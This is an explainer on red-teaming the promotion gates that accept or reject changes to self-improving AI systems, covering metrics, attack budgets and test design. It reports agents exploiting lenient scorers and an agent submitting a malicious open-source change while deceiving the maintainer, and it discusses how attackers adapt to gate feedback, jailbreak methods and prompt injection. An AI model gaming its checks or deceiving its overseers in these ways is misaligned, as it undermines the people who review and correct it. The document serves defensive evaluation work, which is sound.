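# Red-team evaluation of promotion gates: estimating how often a deliberately malicious change is accepted

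## What a promotion gate does and why it is tested with malicious changes

A self-improving AI system changes its own code, the written instructions (prompts) that steer its model, or the model's numerical weights as it runs. A promotion gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change before it goes live. The proposer, which may be a person, a program or an AI model, submits changes but has no part in deciding whether they are accepted. The gate can be a test suite, a minimum benchmark score, an automated or human reviewer, or several of these in sequence.

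Engineers usually judge a gate on ordinary changes, by how many good ones it blocks and how many faulty ones it lets in. A red-team evaluation instead measures the promotion rate, which is the share of malicious proposals the gate accepts. The red team, people or AI models who play the attacker with the owner's consent, designs each proposal to cause a stated harm if the gate promotes it. The method comes from AI control, a line of safety research that treats an AI author as possibly hostile and has it submit backdoored code, meaning code with a concealed way to do harm.

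### The propose, check, promote cycle

In many agent systems now, an agent proposes an update to itself and an automated gate decides whether to apply it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in general terms, and *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) documents a case small enough to trace from end to end. The Infinity Machine, built by one researcher and run in October 2026, is an AI agent that searches for solutions to research problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding smaller quantum circuits. It can also edit its own working parts.

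Ganesan divides the system into a "genome", which the agent may change, and a "kernel", which it cannot write to. The genome holds prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons from earlier runs, and the procedure of the "meta agent", the AI model that proposes the edits. The kernel holds the scorers, the hidden test data, the archive of past versions, the spending limits and the gate itself. Anything that would let the agent alter its own grade belongs in the kernel. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives the reason for such a rule: when agents can modify their own acceptance criteria, a reported gain may come from a changed test rather than better behaviour.

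Each cycle begins when a selector picks a version of the genome to start from. The meta agent reads records of recent runs, looks for weaknesses, and proposes one edit, with a note that states the evidence, the supposed root cause and the predicted improvement. The kernel rejects the edit if it touches anything outside the genome, changes any byte of a kernel-owned file, or changes more than 12 files. If the edit passes this policy check, the kernel grades it on five small programming tasks, three "held-in" and two "held-out", each run once. It accepts the edit only if neither group's score falls by more than 0.03, an allowance for noise, and the cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version. The kernel treats a gain above 0.3 as an anomaly and holds the edit for human review without activating it.

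By the end of October, the gate had graded only one edit that the system had derived itself, a set of four lessons for the playbook. The held-in score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the held-out score stayed at 1.000, but the gate rejected the edit because the cost rose to 2.02 times the old figure. Ganesan concludes that the gate behaved as designed, and it did, but the proposal was harmless. The automatic checks all concern permission, performance or cost. None tests for harm directly, so harm counts against an edit only if it lowers a task score or raises the cost.

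### Chance, selection and design

A harmful change can pass a gate by luck, because it improves the score, or because someone designed it to pass. Distinguishing these causes matters because a remedy for one can do nothing for another, or make it worse.

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) separated luck from true improvement by experiment. It gave AI agents four overlapping written safety rules, ran improvement loops in which each proposal deleted one rule, and recorded which deletions various gates accepted. In AppWorld, a simulated set of apps where the agent could misuse another user's login, the deletions hardly changed the task score. A "greedy" gate, which accepts a change if the new version solves more of a batch of 40 tasks than the old one, still accepted 48% of them. Noise accounts for most of this. When another rule still blocked the harm, the greedy gate accepted 63% of deletions,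 but from the same starting points it also accepted 36% of edits that changed nothing. A "paired" gate, which requires a statistically significant gain on matched tasks, accepted only 4% of deletions. Five of the six greedy loops, but none of the six paired loops, ended with rules that no longer protected against misuse.

A significance test therefore handles luck fairly well, but it does not stop the deletion of a safety rule when that deletion really improves task success. So and colleagues showed this in OpsSim, a simulated operations service where a careless clean-up can delete data still in use. Following the safety rules uses up steps, and with a limit of three steps per task, the main model solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four rules in place and 100% with none. One rule made the agent ask an entry's owner before deleting it. For three of the models, it was the only rule that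 could prevent the harm alone, and the paired gate accepted its deletion in 15 of 20 proposals. A larger batch, which usually reduces noise, made the problem worse. In a variant where the rule lowered task success by 15 percentage points, paired gates with 20 tasks per batch kept all six agents protected, while those with 40 tasks left all six unprotected.

The arithmetic behind both results is short. Let g be the average gain in task success that a change brings, σ the standard deviation of the task-by-task difference, and n the number of tasks, and put

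z = g√n / σ.

So and colleagues approximate the chance of acceptance as Φ(z) for the greedy gate and Φ(z − 1.64) for the paired gate at the 5% level, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A change with no effect has z = 0 and passes the greedy gate about half the time (somewhat less if ties count as rejections) and the paired gate 5% of the time. At z = 3, the greedy gate accepts a change more than 99% of the time and the paired gate about 91%. Neither formula accounts for harm. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists safety losses that can occur without changing the task score, such as wider authority over tools, a missing confirmation step, and weaker refusals.

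None of this involves an attacker, since the loops in these experiments picked the rule to delete at random. A hostile proposer picks its changes with the gate in mind. Moser and colleagues make the general point that once the source of proposals can anticipate the gate, it can "optimize the gate" instead of the goal that the gate stands for. In the formula above, an attacker can choose z, which an honest proposer does not try to control.

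Ganesan recorded a mild version of this. His agents exploited a lenient scorer four times, usually within a single iteration. Of the 39 runs that improved on their starting solution, eight owed the gain wholly or partly to a scorer he later had to fix. These scorers graded research problems and were not the self-improvement gate, and nobody had asked the agents to do harm. In two of the four cases, the agents' own reports disclosed the loophole, which an equally skilled attacker would not do. The four cases still show how quickly a capable model can find a gap between what a check measures and what its author meant it to measure.

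### Why a good record on honest changes is weak evidence

Suppose a gate has judged 10,000 honest proposals, 100 of which were accidentally harmful, and has promoted two of those 100. Its owner can report an error rate of 0.02% per proposal or, more candidly, 2% per harmful proposal. Now suppose both harmful changes it promoted had the same kind of flaw, one the gate has no test for. An attacker who submits only changes with that kind of flaw may see nearly all of them promoted, even though the gate hasn't changed. The 2% was an average over accidental flaws, weighted by how often honest proposers make each kind, and the attacker changes those weights by choosing which flaws to submit.

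Feedback widens the difference between honest authors and attackers. When a change fails, an honest author usually repairs the fault, while an attacker learns something about the gate. How much the attacker learns depends on what the gate reports back and how many attempts it allows. An error rate computed from past honest changes doesn't measure this effect, because nobody submitting them was trying to get a malicious change accepted.

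*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how far its AI model Claude has taken over the company's engineering, reports that an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's codebase before it can merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that such reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This may be a demanding test of how well the reviewer catches honest mistakes, since every one of those bugs had already reached production under the older procedure. But the engineers who wrote them were not hiding anything, so the analysis can't be used to estimate how often the reviewer would pass code deliberately written to look innocent.

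### Why the question is no longer hypothetical

Until recently, nearly all proposed changes came from identifiable people working under contract. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code were attributable to Claude, up from low single digits before February 2025. It considers this count conservative, partly because its attribution method has gaps. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that an amended filing for the company's stock-market listing puts Claude's share of contributions to the codebase above 90% in September 2026. The two figures don't establish a trend. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus never defines a "contribution", and that Anthropic acknowledges in it that no third party has verified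 several of its operating metrics. By either figure, an AI model writes most of the code that reaches the gate, and because the automated reviewer is also Claude, a model of the same family does part of the checking.

None of this implies that Claude submits malicious code to Anthropic. The evidence that an AI agent can submit malicious code comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times across seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project and used deception to press for its approval. The human maintainer, who was in effect the project's promotion gate, rejected the change.

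AISI gives major caveats. Its staff had left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its proper scope. The project belonged to a stranger and was not part of the agent's own system, so this was not a case of self-improvement. Still, nobody had told the agent to attack the project, and AISI judges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

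The incident shows why a rate's denominator matters. Agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, under one unusual set-up. The rate at which maintainers accept such changes has to be calculated from the changes they review, and the incident includes only one such decision, a refusal.

### The quantity to be measured

Write G for the gate, A for the attacker and B for the attack budget, which covers everything the attacker may spend or use: attempts, time, computing power, knowledge of the gate and feedback from it. Then

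p(G, A, B) = the probability that G promotes a malicious proposal from A, when A works within B.

The result depends partly on chance, because the same attacker will not produce the same proposal twice, and a gate that samples test tasks or consults a language model may give different verdicts on identical code. The probability p(G, A, B) is also conditional on an attack. Estimating the risk of harm in a real system would require combining it with the frequency of attacks, which cannot be measured by testing the gate.

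All three arguments matter, because a promotion rate of 3% is hard to interpret without knowing who was attacking and with what. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) defines a gate's false acceptance rate as the probability that it accepts a change drawn from the unsafe ones. This definition has no term for the attacker. It takes the mix of unsafe changes as given, which is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker controls that mix.

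Owners of a system would mostly like to know about the best attacker they could face. The worst-case promotion rate is

p_max(G, B) = the maximum of p(G, A, B) over all attackers A who stay within B.

By definition, no attacker that a red team fields can have a promotion rate above p_max. A high rate in a test therefore shows that the gate is weak, but a low rate may only mean that the attacker was poor. Enlarging the attacker's budget can never lower p_max, because anything possible with a smaller budget remains possible with a larger one. The record on honest changes can give a lower bound on p_max but not an upper bound. If the budget allows an attacker to imitate honest proposers' accidents, p_max is at least the rate at which the gate promotes accidents that cause the same harm.

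For the Infinity Machine's gate, p(G, A, B) is unknown for every A and B, because the only edit the gate has graded was harmless. Ganesan likewise claims no rate for a related risk, that his agents would try to read hidden test data or break out of their sandboxes. He saw no such attempts, but he had not searched the records systematically, and he calls the result "an absence of observed incidents, not a measured rate".

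A gate can reach a worst-case promotion rate of zero by rejecting everything, so a promotion rate should be reported with the false rejection rate, the share of harmless proposals that the same gate rejects under the same settings. Moser and colleagues prove that, in full generality, no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Any gate worth running on an open-ended system will therefore reject some real improvements or accept some changes that are not improvements, and the practical task is to measure how many.

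## Deciding what counts as success and what the attacker may spend

The promotion rate p(G, A, B) is undefined until the evaluator decides which event counts as a success and what the budget B contains. The evaluator should write down both decisions before the test starts, because someone who already knows the results can usually find a definition of success that favors either the gate or the red team.

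### Accepted, live or harmful

A red team could count a malicious change as a success when the gate accepts it, when it goes live in the running system, or only when it does the harm its author intended. Suppose a red team submits 100 malicious proposals and the gate accepts 12. Three of the 12 never go live, because installation fails or a newer edit replaces them first. Of the nine that do, five cause no harm during the test, some because their code has a bug and others because the situation they depend on never arises. The success rate is 12% if success means acceptance, 9% if it means going live, and 4% if it means doing the intended harm.

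Tests of web agents, AI models that browse and act on websites, show such gaps in real data. The usual attack on them is prompt injection, in which a page contains planted text or other content meant to steer the agent. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark with an attacker that adapts to its target, records both whether the agent engages with the planted content and whether the attacker's goal has been met when the run ends. The engagement and completion rates were 52.4% and 17.1% for pop-ups, and 47.0% and 17.8% for "distraction" content. Pop-ups rank higher on engagement and distraction content ranks higher on completion, though the 0.7-point difference in completion could easily be noise. For both attacks, the engagement rate is roughly three times the completion rate.

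Researchers differ on which of these events they count as success. The web-agent benchmark WASP scores both. As *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains, the "intermediate" score counts any run in which the attack diverts the agent, while the "end-to-end" score counts only runs in which the agent completes the attacker's task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the intermediate score out of caution. This is reasonable for people testing their own defence, since it can only raise the attack success rate they report.

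Acceptance is the natural event to count for a promotion gate, because the gate has no influence on what happens afterwards. A rate of realised harm would also reflect the attacker's bugs, and it would depend on how long the test runs, since a concealed fault that stays idle for a week may do damage a year later. But accepting a change that could never do harm isn't the mistake the test is meant to measure. The evaluator therefore counts acceptances only among proposals that an outcome check, a test outside the gate, has shown to do the stated harm. "Promoted" then means accepted by the gate, and the evaluator can report installation and realised harm separately.

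A gate may reject a malicious proposal because it detects the harm or because the code fails a routine test. An evaluation should count these rejections separately, because a gate that stops most malicious changes through routine tests may lose that protection as soon as the attacker writes better code. *Prismata* (2026), which describes a defence for web agents, makes a comparable distinction. With the defence on, the average attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, and the defence actively neutralised an average of 93.1% of attacks. If both averages cover the same attacks, about 6% of attacks failed for some other reason.

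### Counting by attempt or by goal

The following test is invented, and later calculations return to it. A red team chooses 60 attack goals, each a specific harm that it tries to get promoted, and makes five attempts at each, which gives 300 malicious proposals. It uses all five attempts even when an early one succeeds. The gate also judges 600 harmless proposals under the same settings. It promotes six of the malicious proposals, and these six are spread over four goals. So

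promotion rate per attempt = 6/300 = 2.0%

promotion rate per goal = 4/60 = 6.7%.

Both figures are correct. The 2.0% is how often the gate wrongly accepts a single submission, and the 6.7% is how often an attacker with five attempts at a goal succeeds at least once. When every goal receives five attempts, the rate per goal is always between one and five times the rate per attempt. Here it would have been 10% if the six promotions had fallen on six different goals.

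The per-attempt rate also depends on when the red team stops. Had it moved on to the next goal after each first success, it would have recorded four promotions in somewhere between 284 and 298 attempts, a rate of 1.3% or 1.4%. The rate per goal would still have been 6.7%. (Neither rate gives the figure for ten attempts per goal without further assumptions, which are a matter for statistics.)

People who test biometric systems have faced the same choice for years. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which sets the FIDO Alliance's industry certification rules for fingerprint, face and voice recognition, distinguishes an attempt from a "transaction", which consists of one or more attempts and ends when the system accepts or rejects the user. The Alliance certifies error rates per transaction and fixes the maximum number of attempts in advance. It also notes that a finished device may allow,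 for example, five transactions before it asks for a PIN. The certified rate is therefore lower than the chance that someone who uses all five will get in.

Averaging over different types of attack can mislead as much as a badly chosen unit. The FIDO Alliance has laboratories try 14 types of deliberate attack, such as different kinds of fake fingerprint, and measures acceptance for each type separately. If one type always worked and the other 13 never did, the average over equal numbers of trials would be 7.1%, which looks tolerable even though an attacker who knew the right type would always succeed. Similarly, if all four successes among the 60 goals involved one kind of harm, the evaluator should report the rate for that kind beside the overall 6.7%.

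### Reporting false rejections alongside

A gate that rejects everything has a promotion rate of zero, but it also rejects every legitimate change. Gates in use face a milder version of this trade-off. Many produce a score, such as a reviewer's estimate of how suspicious a change looks, and reject changes on the wrong side of a threshold. A stricter threshold usually lowers the promotion rate and raises the false rejection rate. If an evaluator measures the two rates at different thresholds, together they don't describe any gate that could be used.

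The biometric rules exclude this. The vendor sets one threshold, the laboratory keeps it fixed, and the false accept rate must be reported with the false reject rate at that threshold. The FIDO Alliance caps both rates, at 1% false accepts and 7% false rejects for its lowest certification level, and at 0.01% and 5% for its highest.

These false accepts come from "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own finger or face to a system set up for someone else's. Under the rules, this rate provides no information about dedicated attacks, which have separate caps of 15% at the lowest level and 7% at the highest. At the highest level, the permitted rate for deliberate attacks is 700 times the permitted rate for accidental matches. Although these caps are tolerances rather than measurements, they show that an established certification scheme allows for deliberate attacks succeeding far more often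 than accidental matches, and doesn't treat either rate as a substitute for the other.

In principle an owner could choose the threshold by minimising expected cost. Let m be the share of proposals that are malicious, p the promotion rate, f the false rejection rate, H the cost of one promoted malicious change and L the cost of one lost harmless change. The expected cost per proposal is

m·p·H + (1 − m)·f·L.

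But testing the gate can't reveal m, and H may be very hard to estimate. A cap on f requires neither. With a cap of 5%, the gate in the invented test may reject at most 30 of the 600 harmless proposals, and the evaluator reports the promotion rate at the strictest setting within this limit.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that, with few exceptions, papers on chatbot defences don't properly account for over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. *Prismata* shows why this matters. It reports an attack success rate of 0.7%, but also that agents under attack completed only 23.0% of their ordinary tasks with the defence, up from 4.5% without it. The defence clearly helped, but a reader who saw only the 0.7% might not guess that agents still failed to complete more than three quarters of their tasks.

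Besides promoting or rejecting a proposal, some gates can hold it for human review, as Ganesan's does when the gain is suspiciously large. If the evaluator counts a held proposal as neither promoted nor rejected, a gate can score well on both rates by sending every hard case to a person. It is better to treat the person as part of the gate, count the final verdict, and state how many cases needed review. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* similarly reports how often a web agent had to ask for human approval, alongside its attack and task success rates.

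### What the attacker may spend

The attack budget has several parts, and an attacker who is short of one can often make up for it with more of another. The table lists what an evaluator should record, with values for the invented test.

| Part of the budget | What to record | In the 60-goal example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Number per goal, and whether they continue after a success | Five, all used |
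| Time | Hours or days per goal | One day |
| Computing power | Model calls, processor hours or money | $100 per goal |
| Expertise | AI model and version, its tools, any human help | One leading AI model and one software engineer |
| Knowledge of the gate | Access to documents, source code and test data | Internal documents, no source code |
| Feedback | What the attacker sees after each verdict | "Accepted" or "rejected" only |
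| Exclusion | What happens to an attacker after a suspicious rejection | Nothing |

GCG and PAIR, two methods of producing "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse), show how these parts trade against each other. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Beyer and colleagues estimate that this takes 256,000 forward passes through the network (a forward pass computes the model's next output) and 500 backward passes, followed by a single answer from the target. The backward passes require access to a model's weights. PAIR, which uses a second AI model to rewrite the request, needs less computation, only about 60,000 forward passes, but up to 60 answers from the target. Because of such trade-offs, Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or the same success rate. If neither matches, the comparison means little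 unless one attack is better in every respect.

For a self-improving system, the evaluation should state explicitly what the attacker knows about the gate. A proposer that can't write to the gate's code may still be able to read it. An AI proposer may also have learned about the gate from its training data, because engineers often publish test suites and reviewer instructions.

Feedback determines how far an attacker can adapt. In the invented test, the red team sees one of two verdicts after each attempt, so there are at most 2⁴ = 16 possible histories before the fifth attempt. If the red team stops at its first success, it reaches a fifth attempt only after four rejections, so it could have written all five proposals in advance. If the gate also reports which one of ten checks a rejected proposal failed, four rejections can occur in 10⁴ = 10,000 ways, and the attacker can plan a different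 fifth attempt for each. These counts are upper bounds on adaptation and don't measure how much an attacker gains from it. They also exclude anything the red team learns on one goal and reuses on another.

An owner can limit attempts by excluding any proposer whose change the gate has rejected, but that makes false rejections more harmful. If a gate wrongly rejects 5% of harmless proposals, independently each time, an honest proposer who submits 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one rejection (1 − 0.95²⁰). A rule that excludes proposers after one rejection would soon remove most honest ones. The owner could exclude proposers only when a rejected change shows clear signs of malice, but the evaluator would then have to measure how often the gate finds such signs. Exclusion is also hard to define when the proposer is an AI model. The owner can shut out one running copy, but a fresh copy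 of the same model is the same attacker, and excluding the model altogether may end self-improvement.

### Grading a budget with the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has an established method for grading what an attack requires. Its evaluators' manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), calls this attack potential and scores it on five factors. The table gives the range for each factor and a score for the successful attacks in the invented test.

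| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score | 60-goal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to one day) | 19 (over six months) | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (experts in several fields) | 6 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (known to a few individuals) | 3 (restricted) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) | 10 (difficult access) | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several custom-built kinds) | 0 |

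The evaluator adds the points, and a higher total means that the attack demands more of the attacker. A total of 0 to 9 means that the attack needs only "Basic" potential, 10 to 13 "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 "Moderate", 20 to 24 "High", and 25 or more "Beyond High". A product fails the assurance level its developer claims if any successful attack falls within the range that level is supposed to resist. In the manual's example, a product that claims the top level fails because a 21-point attack succeeds against it.

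The attacks in the invented test total 9 points, so the gate would fail at every level. It would also fail if the red team had succeeded on one goal instead of four, because the verdict depends on the lowest-scoring successful attack, not on how often attacks succeed. The two approaches complement each other, since a promotion rate of 6.7% per goal is more informative when the reader also knows that the successful attacks took an expert less than a day.

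The Common Criteria manual states that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the technology, and that the factors can partly replace one another. This substitution is a serious problem when the proposer is an AI. Suppose that finding an attack takes one copy of a model 200 days. That is more than six months, so it scores 19 points for time. If 200 copies can divide the work and finish in a day, the time score is 0. The evaluator might count the extra machines as specialised equipment, which adds 4 points, since the manual gives hundreds of linked PCs as an example. The same amount of work then scores 4 points instead of 19, and the attack's rating drops from Moderate to Basic.

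The scale also adds points for things that an AI proposer may already have. An attack that needs the gate's source code, which a developer normally shares only within specified teams, gets 7 points for knowledge. In the invented test this would raise the total from 9 to 13, making the gate look more resistant. But if the proposer can read that code in its ordinary work, it gets the knowledge without extra effort. The same is true of expertise, because every copy of a capable model has it. An evaluator who keeps the scale should score only what this proposer still has to obtain.

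The method also has no separate entry for the number of attempts. Its worked example is a pass number with 5,026 possible values, guarded by a terminal that locks for an hour after six failures. Since the count of failures resets after five minutes, an attacker can safely make five guesses every five minutes and needs about 42 hours on average. The manual scores this attack at 1 point. The lock only slows the attacker. If five failures led to permanent exclusion instead, the chance of success would be 5 in 5,026, or about 0.1%, provided users picked their numbers at random. For a promotion gate, whether failures delay or exclude the attacker can matter as much as any of the five factors.

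The basic model's treatment of chance fits promotion gates just as poorly. The model leaves out attacks that rely on unlikely accidents, although an evaluator may cite them to justify a different rating. But accidents are fairly likely when a gate judges changes by a noisy benchmark. For example, the greedy gate that So and colleagues tested often accepted edits that changed nothing.

For smartcards, as for AI systems, finding an attack and repeating it can take very different amounts of effort. The smartcard industry has adapted the scale to reflect this. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores the two phases separately and then adds the scores. For AI proposers it would be better to report the two scores without adding them, because one copy can find an attack and pass it to all the others. There are other gaps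 even for ordinary devices. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from a standards body for secure chips and devices, lists the evaluation of software-only products as an unsolved question and notes that attacks in several parts are "not really considered". A proposer could mount such an attack by submitting many small changes over time.

### When two promotion rates can be compared

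Owners often want to know which of two gates is safer, but a different team may have tested each one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, examines when comparisons of this kind are sound. The paper is about jailbreaks, but its argument applies to gates with little change.

An observed success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, and two rates are comparable only if their underlying probabilities are. A medical trial might report that 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one. If the first figure is survival after two years and the second is survival after three, no sample is large enough to make the comparison fair. A sound comparison needs "conceptual coherence", meaning that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and "measurement validity",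 meaning that the observed rates really estimate them. To define the underlying probability, an evaluator has to specify what counts as success, which goals the attacks pursue and how often each occurs, the conditions under which the attacker works, and how results from several attempts combine into one result per goal.

The last of these causes trouble even in well-known work. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported success rates of 0.89 for its own jailbreak and 0.31 for GCG on the same model. The new method had sampled 392 answers per request and kept the most promising, whereas GCG had been allowed one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

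1 − (1 − q)^K,

and with q = 0.01 and K = 392 this is already 0.98. So the 0.89 might reflect a better attack, or mostly a larger number of tries. To see how much repetition alone can do, they sent 160 unaltered "harmful" requests to a related model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly variable. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks on that model had a reported rate of 0.88. Because the two studies used different judges, the small difference between 0.83 and 0.88 isn't informative, but plain repetition evidently accounts for a great deal.

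Suppose that Gate 1 is the gate in the invented test, and that another team tries 100 goals on Gate 2 with one attempt each and gets three promoted, a rate of 3.0%. The matching figure for Gate 1 is the share of its 60 goals that the red team achieved on its first attempt, which can be calculated only from a log of every attempt. Comparing Gate 2 with Gate 1's other rates is misleading, because Gate 2 looks safer against the 6.7% per goal and less safe against the 2.0% per attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that such mismatches are often impossible to repair afterwards unless the experimenters kept very detailed records.

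Two red teams can make the same number of attempts and still have different goals. One may count an hour of wasted computing as a harm, while the other counts only the loss of data. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "harmful" requests about political activities from an earlier benchmark against the policy they were meant to violate. Complying would have been a clear violation in one case, borderline in seven and harmless in two. A high success rate on requests like these doesn't show that a model is unsafe, and the same reasoning applies to a gate that often promotes changes that do only trivial harm.

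The attackers may also differ in skill. *MUZZLE* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for web agents, compared its attacks with WASP's fixed templates on shared goals, with ten runs for each application. The automated attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs and the templates in 20%. The comparison probably favours MUZZLE, because its developers chose goals for which a complete attack was already known. Even so, two identical gates could receive very different scores if one team tested with an attacker like MUZZLE and the other with fixed templates.

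Measurement validity can fail even when everything so far matches. In jailbreak research a judge, often another AI model, decides whether an attack succeeded. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes, then the expected observed rate is

TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which α is 0.5 for two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the expected rates are 0.46 and 0.6. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 for the second. The expected rates differ because the judge makes more false negatives on the first system and more false positives on the second.

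A promotion gate records which changes it accepts, so this kind of error enters mainly through the outcome check. Suppose the true promotion rate is 2.0%, but 10% of the proposals labelled malicious are inert, and the gate accepts 95% of these as it would any ordinary change. The observed rate is then 0.9 × 2.0% + 0.1 × 95% = 11.3%, more than five times the true rate. If the evaluator counts realised harm instead, false alarms accumulate with the number of attempts, as Beyer and colleagues warn for jailbreaks. If a check wrongly reports harm in 1% of harmless outcomes, five independent attempts would produce at least one false success on 4.9% of goals. In a test with 60 goals, that is about three, nearly as many as the four recorded in the invented test.

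In a fair comparison of the two gates, one red team would attack both with the same goals, budget and outcome check, and both gates would be set to the same cap on false rejections. The team should write new proposals for each gate. If it replays proposals developed against Gate 1 on Gate 2, it measures how well Gate 2 resists attacks designed for a different target, which jailbreak researchers call transfer attacks, and Gate 2 will usually look better than it is. None of this is necessary when the aim is only to find out whether a gate can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such red teaming from their criticism, since a single confirmed success shows that the gate can fail.

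## Building the malicious proposals and running them against the gate

A red-team test of a promotion gate has nine steps. Their order matters because an evaluator can unintentionally bias the result by setting the gate's threshold after seeing the attacks, or by checking for harm after seeing the verdicts.

1. Freeze the gate's version and settings.
2. Isolate the test from the live system and the internet.
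3. Build the malicious proposals.
4. Confirm with an outcome check that each one does its stated harm.
5. Mix in harmless proposals.
6. Submit everything to the real gate.
7. Read the gate's decisions directly.
8. Repair the gaps.
9. Test the repaired gate with new attacks.

If the attacker writes each proposal after seeing the verdict on the last one, steps 3 to 7 repeat for every attempt.

### Freezing the gate and isolating the test

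A promotion rate describes one version of a gate. If an operator adjusts a threshold during the test, or a provider updates the AI model that acts as reviewer, the rate combines results from two different gates. The evaluator should record the exact version of every part, including the reviewer's prompt. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), which tests whether agents that copy and replace themselves keep to their permissions, ties each system it examines to an immutable revision of the code. Thresholds should also be fixed before the test. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested scanners that look for malicious "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend an AI agent. For scanners that only count alerts, it chose the cut-offs on separate development data and froze them before the test.

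Isolation protects outsiders, whom AISI's agents reached because staff had left internet access on. It also protects the measurement, since an attack that alters the gate's own files would spoil every later trial. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, ran his attacks in a separate work area and verified that the installed programs, the main code branch and the frozen specifications were bit-for-bit identical before and after each run. But isolation must not hide the harm the test is meant to detect. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), an evaluation of a gate for changes to a personal health assistant's instructions, used invented mailboxes and disabled sending. The assistant could still save drafts, so a leak would show up as a draft disclosing private details to an outsider.

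### What makes a malicious proposal valid

A malicious proposal is valid if the system is safe without it, unsafe with it, and still passes its ordinary tests. If the system was unsafe already, the proposal didn't cause the harm. The other two conditions rule out inert changes and changes that the gate would reject for an ordinary fault.

Ram, Horner and colleagues (2026) automated all three conditions in *GraftyVul*. Their system uses AI agents to take a vulnerability that a security company found in a client's code and build an equivalent one into a working open-source program. The agent that inserts it may submit the change only if the program's existing tests pass. A script hides a secret value, called a flag, where normal use of the program can't reach it. Another agent writes an exploit, which counts only if it fails on the original program and retrieves or alters the flag in the changed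 one. This process produced 212 verified programs in five languages. The flag is a good outcome check because nobody has to judge whether harm occurred. However, the checks don't measure whether the flaw looks innocent, so the changes would need more work to resemble those of a skilled attacker.

Reverting a malicious change helps confirm that it caused the observed harm. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system that repairs vulnerabilities and checks that the exploit fails with each repair in place and works again once the system removes it. Without the second check, a repair that merely broke the program would look like a success. For a malicious proposal, the harm should appear when evaluators apply the change and disappear when they revert it, which makes it unlikely that something left over from an earlier trial caused the harm. *SkillSentry* (2026) applies the same idea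 to agent skills and also checks whether the skill's advertised task requires the effect. For example, a backup tool has to read many files, so that alone doesn't make it malicious.

The outcome check also needs an "inconclusive" result besides yes and no. *P2Patch* (2026) describes another repair system, which records an exploit as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, and treats timeouts and failed builds as inconclusive. An evaluator should set inconclusive proposals aside before running the rest through the gate, and report how many there were.

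Many candidates can fail such a check. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) generated malicious skills and kept only those whose harmful behaviour they could observe in a sandbox. Of the attacks carried in code, 94.5% passed, compared with 75.8% of those carried in written instructions, which work only if the agent follows them. The gate in the earlier example has a true promotion rate of 2.0% and accepts 95% of inert changes. If the 24.2% of written attacks that failed the check were all inert and stayed in the test, the gate's observed promotion rate would be 24.5%.

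Whether a change is harmful can also depend on the system that receives it. *Safe Personal RSI* tested two deliberately risky edits to the assistant's instructions. On Qwen3-14B, a small open model, the milder edit raised the number of attack runs with a violation from 21 to 39 out of 140, and the stronger one raised it to 55. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the edits caused at most one. Qwen3-14B had violations even without the edits, so for a system that behaves partly at random, the test for a harmful change has to compare violation rates with and without the change, rather than require that the system be safe without it and unsafe with it.

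The gate in that study rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt the edits across three models, 12 for risk and 8 for poor performance. These results don't establish a promotion rate of 1 in 21, because the attempts reuse the same two edits, with automatic repairs tried along the way, and because the gate had almost no harm to detect on GPT-5.6 Sol.

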